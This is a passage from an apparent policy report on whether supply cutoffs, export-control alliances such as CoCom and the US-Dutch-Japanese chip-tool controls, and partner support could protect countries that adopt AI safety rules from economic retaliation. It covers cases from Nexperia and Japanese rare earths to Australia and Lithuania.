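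On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, so that he could block or reverse decisions by the chipmaker Nexperia that could harm the company or Europe's supply of chips. The government cited "serious governance shortcomings" and a risk that vital technical knowledge would leave Europe (*Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). A Dutch court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled its owner, Wingtech.

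American export controls were part of the background. Wingtech was on the Entity List, so the affiliates rule had begun to cover Nexperia the day before the order. According to court records, US officials had told the Dutch in June that the company would probably need a new chief executive to win an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

In early October 2025, China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting chips. The chips often cost only a few cents, but carmakers have to test a substitute before using it, and many had little stock. Honda had to shut a factory in Mexico, according to AP's *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025), and carmakers elsewhere warned that they were running low on chips.

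China began allowing exports for civilian use after the Trump–Xi meeting. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order, calling China's steps "a show of goodwill" (Dutch government, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, thinks pressure from the car industry may have contributed. The concession was partial, because the court's suspension of Zhang stayed in force. Nexperia also still had to tell the minister about certain transfers, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*.

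Nexperia's court-appointed managers say its Chinese subsidiaries have since become, in effect, separate and under Wingtech's control (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). The Chinese side has found other sources of wafers and restarted the Dongguan plant, while the Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. In November 2026 Nexperia sought $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others, partly for building a rival supply chain (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026)). On 11 November an Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech, under threat of fines, not to obstruct Nexperia's business. Wingtech says the fines could reach €300 million and that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

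A second export ban would therefore hurt less than the first. But that protection came from a year of duplicated investment and litigation, and the managers are still looking for outside investors.

### Did diversification protect Japan?

Japan has had longer than any other country to prepare for a rare-earth cutoff. In September 2010 it detained the captain of a Chinese trawler near islands that both countries claim. Traders soon reported that rare-earth shipments to Japan had stopped, and Japan released the captain within days. China denied ordering an embargo, and the researchers Amy King and Shiro Armstrong later found no uniform fall in Japan's import data, so the scale of the cutoff is uncertain. Japanese companies and officials still treated the episode as a warning.

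At the time, Japan bought about 90% of its rare earths from China. The Japanese government paid for recycling, substitutes and stockpiles, and in 2011 a state agency and the trading house Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company. By the early 2020s, China's share had fallen to about 60%.

China tested that progress after November 2025, when Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japanese forces could become involved in a war over Taiwan. The dispute had nothing to do with technology controls, but China used the same kind of leverage. In January 2026 it tightened controls on dual-use goods bound for Japan without specifying which items they covered (Chavez, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*, 2026). China exported no dysprosium or terbium, two heavy rare earths used in high-performance magnets, to Japan in the first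 five months of the year (The Straits Times, *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan*, 2026). Exports of some forms of tungsten, which car plants need for cutting tools, also fell to zero, while exports of light rare earths continued.

The fall from 90% to 60% was an average across all rare earths, and most of the improvement was in light ones. Japan still depended on China for nearly all its dysprosium and terbium, which are heavy rare earths. A manufacturer that uses 98 tonnes of light rare earths and 2 tonnes of heavy ones could buy 57 tonnes of the light ones and all the heavy ones from China. Its overall dependence would be only 59%, yet a Chinese cutoff of heavy rare earths would stop every product that needs them. The G7 countries have pledged to rely on any one country for no more than 60% of their rare earths by 2030, but a country could meet that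 target and still depend on China for all its heavy rare earths.

Recycling and stockpiles gave Japanese companies more protection. Mitsubishi Materials, a large tungsten processor, got about 70% of its raw material from scrap. Other companies drew on stockpiles, but by July the shortages had begun to affect the wider economy, according to corporate filings described in *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026). In October Takaichi was still looking for new suppliers and agreed to cooperate with Germany on critical minerals (*Japan, Germany leaders target closer ties on critical minerals*, Japan Today).

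When The Straits Times reported on the curbs in June, more than seven months after Takaichi made the remarks, she had refused to retract them. Japan's preparations probably made refusing easier, but there may be other reasons. The Straits Times judged the 2026 curbs less severe than those of 2010, and backing down over Taiwan might have hurt Takaichi politically more than releasing a fishing captain hurt the earlier government.

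### What the United States can cut off

American companies supply advanced chips, design software, cloud services and many of the best AI models, so the United States could also respond to a foreign AI safety rule by cutting off supplies. It has the legal powers to do this and has used several of them for other purposes. In April 2018 it barred American suppliers from selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and software and stopped its main operations within a month. Trump lifted the ban that July, after Xi asked for help and ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and replace its board.

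A chip cutoff works more slowly against a country that already has data centres, because installed chips keep running. The country mainly loses the ability to expand. If frontier computing power kept doubling every six months, a country that could add nothing for two years would fall behind by a factor of 2<sup>4</sup> = 16.

Providers can cut off cloud and software services immediately. After the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, AP reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The case involved one official, not a country, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European alternative. Just Security warns that governments could similarly force AI companies to act as tools of foreign policy, since a handful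 of companies can withdraw access at will.

The best-documented cutoff of frontier models came in June 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order under US export controls to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order did not detail the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but argued that the technique exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)).

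Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, citing Lutnick's letter, reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing future models, and report malicious activity.

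The order's stated purpose was close to that of a safety rule, and it was not retaliation against another government. It still showed that Washington could cut foreign users off from a leading model within hours. Users cannot stockpile access to a model that runs on someone else's servers. They could switch to another model, but many of the strongest alternatives were also American, and OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A model that users have downloaded and run on their own machines is much harder to take away.

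The June order was hard to maintain because it harmed American customers. A later order might harm them less, because companies now have a reason to build nationality checks, which Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises them to consider. Those checks would let the government cut off one country without cutting off others, as mineral licences do.

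### How quickly does a cutoff lose its power?

Supply cutoffs have won concessions quickly. The London talks came about two months after China introduced licence requirements in April, the truce came three weeks after its October rules, and the Dutch minister suspended the Nexperia order about seven weeks after making it. But the concessions were limited, since the main American restrictions on chipmaking machines stayed in place and Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia.

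A cutoff is usually expected to lose force because frightened buyers invest in alternatives, and buyers have invested. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price well above the market price. The United States, Australia and Japan are backing a gallium plant in Western Australia that could supply about a tenth of world demand.

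Building alternative supplies takes much longer than making concessions. MP Materials does not expect to open its new magnet factory until 2028. Fifteen years after the 2010 dispute, Japan still had no adequate substitute for Chinese heavy rare earths, and China still dominated the later stages of magnet production. Supplier countries can also discourage rivals by resuming sales. Rare-earth prices soared after 2010, then collapsed, and Molycorp, the previous owner of MP Materials' American mine, went bankrupt in 2015. The minimum price for MP Materials is meant to protect it from a similar collapse.

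American cutoffs have had a similar effect on China. Huawei lost access to chips made by TSMC in September 2020, and nearly three years later it launched a phone with an advanced chip made in China. Rhodium argues that the US controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Yet in mid-2025 the US government estimated that Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and the higher estimates Rhodium cites were around 700,000. Nvidia had already shipped 3.6 million of its Blackwell chips that year.

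A government that adopts an AI safety rule therefore cannot count on new mines or factories to protect it during the first few years, when retaliation is most likely. Stockpiles are quicker to build, and for some materials they are cheap. The United States uses roughly 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year, so at an assumed price of $1,000 a kilogram, a two-year reserve would cost about $40 million. Finished parts are harder to stockpile because carmakers use many different ones and change the designs.

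## Did export-control alliances hold together under pressure?

A country that refuses to export a technology loses the sale at once, and an ally's companies may take the customer. Governments that limited the supply of AI chips would be tempted for years to make those sales, while the target looked for ways to retaliate. Two alliances have faced this problem. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) restricted Western technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. Since 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have all restricted sales to China of machines that make advanced chips.

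The Soviet Union had far less economic leverage over the West than China has today, so CoCom is weak evidence about retaliation from outside. It is better evidence about strains between allies, because its worst crisis came when the United States punished its allies' companies.

### CoCom's lists and vetoes

CoCom began with seven members and had 17 by 1989, including most of NATO and Japan. It had no treaty. Members had no legal duty to follow its decisions, and their representatives met in secret in Paris, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). This informality helped some governments take part, because they would have found an embargo hard to defend in parliament. West German officials thought CoCom would probably collapse if anyone tried to make it a formal organisation.

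Members kept separate lists of weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered civilian products with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. They agreed not to sell some of these products without permission and to sell others only in limited quantities. For a third group of products, they only had to monitor how the buyer used them and report the sale.

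Every member had to agree before the group could add an item, remove one or allow an exception. If a French company wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a Polish factory, France took the request to a weekly meeting, where any other member could block it. In 1977 members had 1,087 such requests before them. They approved 836 and rejected 31. Exporters withdrew some of the others, and some were still pending. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 rejected requests. Yet American exporters had made 419 of the 1,087 requests, probably because they led the world in computers.

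A government could override a refusal by declaring a national interest, but a State Department official thought this had happened only about a dozen times in 30 years. Governments more often kept an awkward sale off the agenda, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

The unanimity rule stopped the United States from adding goods that its allies considered harmless. It also let a single member keep an outdated item on the list. *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (National Academies, 1987) proposed dropping unanimity for removals, because members forced to keep a control they no longer believed in might enforce it carelessly.

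### Why members stayed

American aid had its greatest influence on the alliance at the beginning. In 1949 aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. Bown (2023) observes that the allies reached unanimity easily while they depended on that aid. In the Battle Act, the United States threatened to end aid to any country that exported restricted goods to communist states, but it never carried out the threat. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than the aid.

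CoCom lasted almost 40 more years, which suggests that aid was not the only reason to belong. When the Office of Technology Assessment interviewed West German and French officials in the late 1970s, they complained about American delays and inconsistency but did not question the need to keep military technology from the Soviet Union. European companies also depended on American components and needed US permission to re-export them. CoCom's list gave Japan a convenient excuse to refuse if China or the Soviet Union asked for ships or aircraft with military uses.

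*Economic Containment* (1992), the standard history of CoCom by the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, distinguishes a strategic embargo, which withholds goods that would directly help an enemy's armed forces, from economic warfare, which tries to weaken its whole economy. Allies generally accepted the embargo but resisted economic warfare. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 118 by 1958, reflecting that resistance. CoCom survived partly because its members agreed to restrict fewer goods.

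### The gas pipeline dispute

In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law. President Reagan blamed Moscow and stopped American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. Washington also proposed putting oil and gas equipment on CoCom's list. The allies resisted because they wanted the gas, their companies had contracts to build the pipeline's compressor stations, and they did not regard the equipment as military.

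In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American designs. It applied even to contracts they had already signed. Several European manufacturers relied on turbine technology from General Electric, so they had to choose between breaking a contract and breaking American law.

Britain forbade four companies to obey the American ban. France ordered Dresser France, a Dallas company's subsidiary, to deliver its compressors, and West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their contracts. In a related case, a Dutch court ordered an American-owned company to deliver seismic equipment that the ban covered. When companies delivered anyway, Washington cut off their access to American exports, but it soon narrowed the penalty to oil and gas equipment. European leaders also pointed out that the United States was still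 selling grain to the Soviet Union.

Reagan lifted the ban on 13 November. He said the allies had agreed to tighten controls on strategic goods and to study their dependence on Soviet energy, though France denied being party to any agreement. The pipeline opened in 1984.

European governments succeeded in 1982, whereas their blocking statute failed to keep companies in Iran in 2018. In 1982 they gave direct orders to particular factories, and the American penalty was limited, with no threat to cut the companies off from the dollar. Washington also needed the same governments to accept new American nuclear missiles in 1983.

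CoCom became stronger after the quarrel. Its members had held their first ministerial meeting in 25 years in January 1982, and they met again in 1983 and 1985. They added machine tools, software and chipmaking equipment to the control list and settled a ten-year argument over computers by taking the less powerful ones off it. The National Academies panel found that the allies had never seriously disagreed about keeping military technology from Moscow. They objected to the United States applying its law inside their countries and using trade controls to punish Soviet conduct in general.

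But the resentment lasted. The panel found that European companies often ignored the requirement to ask Washington before re-exporting American goods. In 1986 the European Parliament urged governments to adopt laws like the one Britain had used.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The next crisis involved companies that broke rules their own governments had accepted. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled machines for milling ship propellers, and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied the controls. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler model. An employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985, but Japan at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial.

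The case became public in 1987. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports that American analysts had found advanced propellers that made Soviet submarines harder to track. Soviet submarines had begun getting quieter before the machines arrived, so it is hard to say how much difference the sale made.

Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and the chairman and president of its parent company, Toshiba, resigned. Japan then raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and hired more inspectors. Norway closed the trading company involved and tightened its own rules. The US Senate voted to ban all Toshiba products, but American companies that used Toshiba's parts lobbied against the ban. In 1988, Congress passed a law that for three years banned imports only from the two companies directly responsible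 and stopped the US government from buying most of their parent companies' products.

American pressure worked much better in this case than in the pipeline dispute. Japan and Norway could punish the companies without giving up any authority, because the sales had broken Japanese and Norwegian law. Washington was asking them to enforce a promise they had made, whereas in 1982 it had asked European governments to stop trade they had approved.

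A member of an AI coalition would probably accept demands to punish its chipmaker for smuggling restricted chips, but it might fight a demand to stop sales that the coalition had never agreed to restrict.

### Who controls the machines that make chips

In October 2022 the United States acted alone. American toolmakers lost Chinese customers while their Dutch and Japanese competitors kept theirs, so Washington had a commercial reason as well as a security one to bring the other two governments in. The three reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Each then wrote its own rules, which TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review* outlines:

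| Country | Main toolmakers | Controls on exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Certain tools for advanced logic and memory chips, with stricter licensing for particular companies and factories |
| Netherlands | ASML | No EUV machines; licences for the more advanced immersion DUV machines |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Canon | Licences for 23 categories of equipment since July 2023 |

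DUV (deep-ultraviolet) machines are the generation before EUV. They print circuits with longer-wavelength light, and the immersion versions pass that light through water to sharpen the image.

The United States used both persuasion and pressure. It had lobbied the Dutch government since 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China. American export rules can also cover foreign machines that contain American technology, such as the light sources ASML makes in San Diego. In October 2023 the United States used such a rule to restrict some older ASML machines. A year later the Dutch government began licensing those machines itself, so that ASML would apply to The Hague instead of Washington. When the United States widened its rules on foreign-made tools in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had their own controls.

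### China's threats to the partners

China put pressure on all three countries. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American memory maker. Its ambassador in The Hague warned that Beijing would not simply accept the Dutch limits, and China announced its licensing requirement for gallium and germanium exports within days of the limits' publication. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with severe retaliation if it further restricted sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota feared that China would cut off minerals needed to make cars.

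Neither partner repealed its controls, and the Dutch extended theirs in 2024 and 2025. China may have held back because it still needed ASML's older machines and the engineers who maintain them. This is an inference, but if it is right, the remaining trade protected the Netherlands, and a complete embargo would have removed that protection. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects China to make an example of the Netherlands if Washington forces ASML to stop servicing machines in China.

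The threat to Japan may have delayed tighter rules, but it is hard to tell because Japan also had its own commercial reasons to avoid restricting maintenance.

### What still reached China

The ban on EUV machines has held completely. ASML has never shipped one to China, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, notes. But older machines can do some of the same work. The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

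*k* × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and *k* depends on the process. With *k* at 0.28, an immersion DUV machine (λ = 193 nanometres, NA = 1.35) prints features of about 40 nanometres, and a standard EUV machine (λ = 13.5 nanometres, NA = 0.33) prints features of about 11 nanometres. A factory can get finer patterns from a DUV machine by splitting a layer into several exposures, but each extra exposure costs money and adds errors. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used this technique to make the advanced chip in Huawei's 2023 phone.

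China's share of ASML's revenue rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 36% in 2024, partly because Chinese companies stocked up on these machines before the rules tightened. The share has since fallen to about a fifth.

Maintenance is another gap in the controls. Chipmaking machines need spare parts and regular adjustment. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American companies are barred from servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies can still do so, including for machines their governments would no longer let them sell. Early in 2025 the Trump administration asked both governments to close this gap, but it was still open when Congress took up the issue the following year.

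The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that the European controls are effective and that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). That may be true of illegal shipments, but Washington is mostly worried about trade that Dutch and Japanese law allows.

### Washington sets its allies a deadline

The MATCH Act, which legislators from both parties introduced in April 2026, would replace negotiation with a timetable. US agencies would first identify the most important equipment and factories. The March draft in the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) also required them to name the allies without matching controls. Allies would have 150 days after the bill became law to match American restrictions on sales and servicing. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American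 controls to their equipment.

US legislators narrowed a bill on Chinese chipmaking after objections. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that the new version would still bar foreign companies from selling to certain factories of the Chinese chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. Servicing equipment in restricted factories would require a licence, but officials would no longer have to refuse applications by default.

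According to Reiners, the bill looked unlikely to pass until it emerged in the autumn that Nvidia chips had been smuggled to China. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress hopes to pass by the end of the year. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports a JPMorgan estimate that the proposed controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. It also quotes a European official who said the White House had answered complaints by describing the bill as Congress's initiative.

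The Dutch response resembles the European one in 1982, though so far it has been political. Members of parliament wrote to Congress arguing that the bill could damage the technological lead it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," Šefčovič said afterwards, as quoted in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

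The Netherlands is still working with the United States. It joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to reduce members' reliance on China for chip and AI supplies, though it still objects to the bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*. In December Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, called the bill too broad and said it might be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

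Reiners notes that if the bill passes, the president will still have some discretion over how strictly to enforce it. That could reduce the harm to ASML, but the company would depend on decisions in Washington that could change at any time.

### The two alliances compared

| | CoCom | Chip-equipment controls |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threat | Soviet forces that directly threatened most members | China, which worries the United States more than its partners |
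| Members | 7, later 17 | 3 |
| Side-payments | Large American aid at first | Exemptions from some American rules |
| Scope | Weapons, nuclear materials and many industrial goods | Chipmaking tools, with growing pressure to include servicing |
| Leader's reliability | Strict with allies, but sought many exceptions and sold grain | Strict on tools, but has relaxed some chip controls |

Lind and Mastanduno argue that cooperation is harder now because China threatens America's partners less directly than the Soviet Union did, those partners trade with China far more, and the United States has less to offer them. The SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026) contrasts the tariffs that Washington now charges its allies with the economic benefits that once compensated CoCom's members.

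The small number of members, however, makes the alliance easier to hold together. Three governments can agree more easily than 17, and nobody outside the group makes equivalent lithography machines. The EUV ban is especially secure because only one company makes the machines, so no ally can take the lost sales. Controls on other tools are more vulnerable because companies in different member countries compete to sell them. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, for example, each have reason to complain if the other faces looser rules. An AI coalition would therefore find it easiest to maintain a limit on an input that only one or two members supply.

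The goals of both alliances also tended to grow. Lind and Mastanduno trace the expansion of CoCom-era controls to the overlap between civilian and military technology, the use of trade to punish Soviet behaviour, and competition among American politicians to look tough. During the 1970s the Pentagon shifted its attention from finished products to the knowledge needed to make them, which covered far more of the civilian economy. The Biden administration promised a "small yard" of restricted technology with a "high fence" around it, but had widened the range of restricted technology by the time it left office.

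Broader controls cost partner countries more, and those costs are harder to justify when the country leading the controls makes exceptions for its own exporters. European governments resented losing pipeline contracts while American farmers sold grain. The Dutch government can now ask why ASML should give up sales of older machines to China when Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips there. The comparison is not exact, since a machine can produce chips for years, but it weakens the American case in Dutch politics.

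### Did shared ideology make CoCom easier?

The political scientist Mark Haas instead argues, in Drezner's summary, that CoCom succeeded because the democracies and right-wing dictatorships in the American-led coalition all strongly opposed communism. Today Asia has many more illiberal governments than liberal ones, and Haas expects the illiberal ones to be much less willing to join the United States against China.

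CoCom's membership fits Haas's argument fairly well. Portugal joined in 1952 under an anti-communist dictatorship, so members did not need to share a commitment to democracy. But Sweden and Switzerland, both democratic and capitalist, stayed outside to preserve their neutrality, although they cooperated informally. CoCom also eased its controls on exports to China in the 1980s, when China was still under Communist rule. China had become an opponent of Moscow by then, which suggests that members cared about the military threat as well as ideology. Haas could reply that China's market reforms had also narrowed the ideological gap.

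Ideology explains less about the chip alliance. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan are all democracies that distrust China's government, which may have helped them agree in 2023. Their shared ideology did not prevent the dispute over servicing or the MATCH Act. Those disagreements are about money and about who decides what Dutch and Japanese companies may sell.

Haas's argument matters more for controls on the chips themselves. Smugglers have moved Nvidia chips to China through Singapore, and data centres in many countries can rent computing power to Chinese developers. A coalition that wanted to track chips would need help from governments that do not share its members' politics, and would have to offer them something in return, such as reliable access to chips.

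### Rules on paper and rules in practice

An export-control alliance can keep all its members yet stop restricting anything important. After CoCom closed in 1994, many of its members helped set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 participating countries. Lind and Mastanduno describe it as a forum for exchanging information. Russia, a member, has obstructed updates to its common control list. The list includes EUV machines, but each government decides for itself whether to sell them, so keeping them out of China depends on the Dutch ban.

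CoCom restricted much more than that, but outsiders found its effect hard to measure. An official who had run the Pentagon's export controls estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Soviets still obtained much Western technology through smuggling, spying and purchases in third countries. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not use that technology well. Chinese companies are much better at using what they obtain, so the same amount of leakage would probably do more damage to today's controls.

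The number of exceptions can also be misleading. CoCom approved about 96% of the exception requests it received and decided in 1977, but exporters may not have applied for sales they expected it to refuse. A better test is whether the target can do what the rule was meant to prevent. By that standard, the chip-equipment controls have partly succeeded. Chinese factories can make some advanced chips, but without EUV machines they make fewer of them and at higher cost. The members of an AI agreement could apply the same test by estimating how much computing power outsiders had gained despite the rules.

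## Do partners defend a country singled out for economic punishment?

China's need for Dutch lithography machines probably gave the Netherlands some protection when Beijing objected to its export controls. Many members of an AI coalition would supply nothing so hard to replace, so they would depend more on their partners. Partners can buy the goods that the retaliator refuses, compensate exporters who lose money, or threaten to retaliate themselves, but they have seldom done much of this. Several countries have kept their policies anyway, mostly because the punishment cost them less than they feared.

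### How often has Chinese pressure worked?

*Deny, Deflect, Deter* (Reynolds and Goodman, 2023), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), examined eight cases in which China put economic pressure on a government. It rated each case on whether China got the immediate change it wanted and whether China benefited overall.

| Target | What China objected to | What the target did | Immediate result for China | Overall result for China |
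|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2010 | Arrest of a fishing captain | Released him but did not apologise | Mixed | Mixed loss |
| Norway, 2010 | Nobel Peace Prize for a Chinese dissident | Restored normal relations in 2016 | Mixed | Mixed |
| Philippines, 2012 | Attempt to arrest Chinese fishing crews | Lost control of a disputed shoal | Win | Mixed win |
| South Korea, 2016 | American missile-defence system | Kept it but promised not to add more | Mixed | Mixed loss |
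| Mongolia, 2016 | Visit by the Dalai Lama | Expressed regret and said it would not invite him again | Mixed win | Mixed win |
| Canada, 2018 | Arrest of a Huawei executive | Exchanged prisoners with China in 2021 | Mixed | Mixed loss |
| Australia, 2017 and 2020 | Law on foreign interference, then a call for a Covid-19 inquiry | Kept its policies | Loss | Loss |
| Lithuania, 2021 | "Taiwanese" office in its capital | Kept the office's name | Loss | Loss |

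Reynolds and Goodman conclude that Chinese coercion is not very effective, but that depends partly on what counts as success. They treat the harder line taken by South Korea's next president and Canada's later exclusion of Huawei from its 5G networks as failures for China, though both might have happened without the coercion. For AI safety rules, the immediate result matters more, since a retaliating country may only need to delay them. By that measure, China got most of what it wanted in two cases and something in four others.

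The sample also leaves out what may be China's easiest victories. Reynolds and Goodman chose varied cases rather than a random sample, and they excluded threats that China never carried out, so a government that gave in to a warning would be missing. They do mention that 19 states stayed away from the 2010 Nobel ceremony at China's request.

In *Examining China's Coercive Economic Tactics*, testimony to the US Congress, Cha (2023) thinks coercion works from Beijing's perspective. He counts 18 countries and more than 123 companies that China has targeted since 2008, and he includes other governments' silence among his examples of success. For instance, South Korea and Germany said nothing when China imposed a security law on Hong Kong, after Beijing had punished a Korean company and banned German pork. Silence is weak evidence that coercion worked, because governments avoid quarrels for many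 reasons, but a count of open concessions would miss it.

Newer datasets are larger, such as the one by Cha, Kim and Lim (2026), which has more than 600 cases of Chinese pressure on states, companies and individuals. A single success rate for all of them would be a poor guide to how often governments give in, because a clothing company can apologise for a T-shirt far more easily than a state can repeal a law.

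Most governments that resisted had little to lose. South Korea's central bank estimated that China's measures reduced the country's growth by only 0.4%, whereas research suggests sanctions begin to work when they cost about 2% of national income. China also tends to spare imports it needs, and a study by Fuchs found that its restrictions faded after about a year on average, according to The Diplomat's *Data Shows China's Coercive Diplomacy Isn't Working* (2023). China's pressure worked best against Mongolia, which was in a recession, and the Philippines, which had a weak political system. Poorer members of an AI coalition would probably need help first.

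### Australia found other buyers

In April 2020 Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Over the following months China restricted imports of Australian barley, beef, wine, coal, cotton, timber and lobster. A list of 14 Chinese grievances, leaked that November, included Australia's exclusion of Huawei from its 5G network and its law against foreign interference.

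In the first year, Australia's exports to China in the affected industries fell by about $4 billion. The Australian Treasury estimated that exporters made up $3.3 billion of this in new markets, which left a loss of $0.7 billion, or about 0.3% of the country's exports. When China stopped buying Australian coal, for example, it bought more from other suppliers. Those suppliers had less to sell to their other customers, so buyers in India, Japan and South Korea turned to Australia.

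Winemakers had a harder time, because China had been their most lucrative market and imposed tariffs of more than 200%. But China did not restrict iron ore, since Australia supplied more than 60% of its iron ore imports. Australia's total exports to China rose by 10% in value after the call for an inquiry.

The world market helped Australia more than its allies did. No government retaliated on its behalf, and American coal companies increased their sales to China at Australia's expense. Allied support was mostly military and diplomatic, such as the AUKUS security pact Australia signed with the United States and Britain in 2021. Australia challenged the barley and wine tariffs at the WTO. It paused the barley case in April 2023 in exchange for a Chinese review of the tariffs, and China dropped the barley tariffs that August and the wine tariffs in March 2024. By then Australia had a new government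 that spoke more softly about China but had kept the policies Beijing disliked.

A country that lost sales over an AI safety rule could find new buyers, as Australia did, if it exported coal or grain. This would be harder for a maker of specialised equipment, which has fewer possible customers, and it would not help a country that had lost access to a material or service it needed.

### Lithuania's partners

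In 2021 Lithuania allowed Taiwan to open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese", where most countries insist on "Taipei". China downgraded diplomatic relations, and Lithuania disappeared from the Chinese customs database, so importers could not clear Lithuanian goods. Lithuania's exports to China in December 2021 were down 91% from a year earlier, according to a European Commission figure cited by Cha.

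China had bought only about 1% of Lithuania's exports, so even a complete ban would have done little direct harm to Lithuania's economy. China therefore put pressure on companies elsewhere in the EU that used Lithuanian parts, and some German firms reported that it had blocked their goods. The tactic, which Reynolds and Goodman describe as new for China, partly worked. Some Europeans called on Lithuania to back down, and its president expressed regret over the name of Taiwan's office in Vilnius. Lithuanian laser makers, who depended heavily on exports, lost market share to competitors in Germany, France and the Netherlands. Companies in partner countries thus had reasons both to press Lithuania to back down and to take its customers.

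Lithuania did receive offers of help. Taiwan announced a $200 million investment fund and a $1 billion credit programme, and the US Export-Import Bank offered $600 million in export credit. In 2022 the European Commission confirmed that €130 million in aid for affected companies complied with EU subsidy rules, but the money came from Lithuania's own budget.

The EU also took China to the WTO in January 2022. Two years later it suspended the case, citing technical reasons, and in January 2025 the case lapsed without a ruling. Some trade had resumed by then, and the embargo was hard to prove because China had never announced it and denied it existed.

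Reynolds and Goodman's verdict that China lost now looks premature. After the 2024 election, Lithuania's new government set out to restore full diplomatic relations with Beijing. In February 2026 Prime Minister Inga Ruginienė said that opening the office under the name "Taiwanese" had been a mistake, though the office still had that name. Disappointment with Taiwanese investment and ordinary party politics also contributed to the change, so Chinese pressure does not fully explain it. But Lithuania's resistance lasted only until its voters changed the government.

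### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The Lithuanian dispute sped up work on a law that lets the EU retaliate as a group. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, applies when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. A tariff threat meant to force the repeal of an AI safety rule would appear to qualify. The procedure has four main steps:

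1. The European Commission examines the measure or threat, normally within four months. It can choose whether to open an examination.
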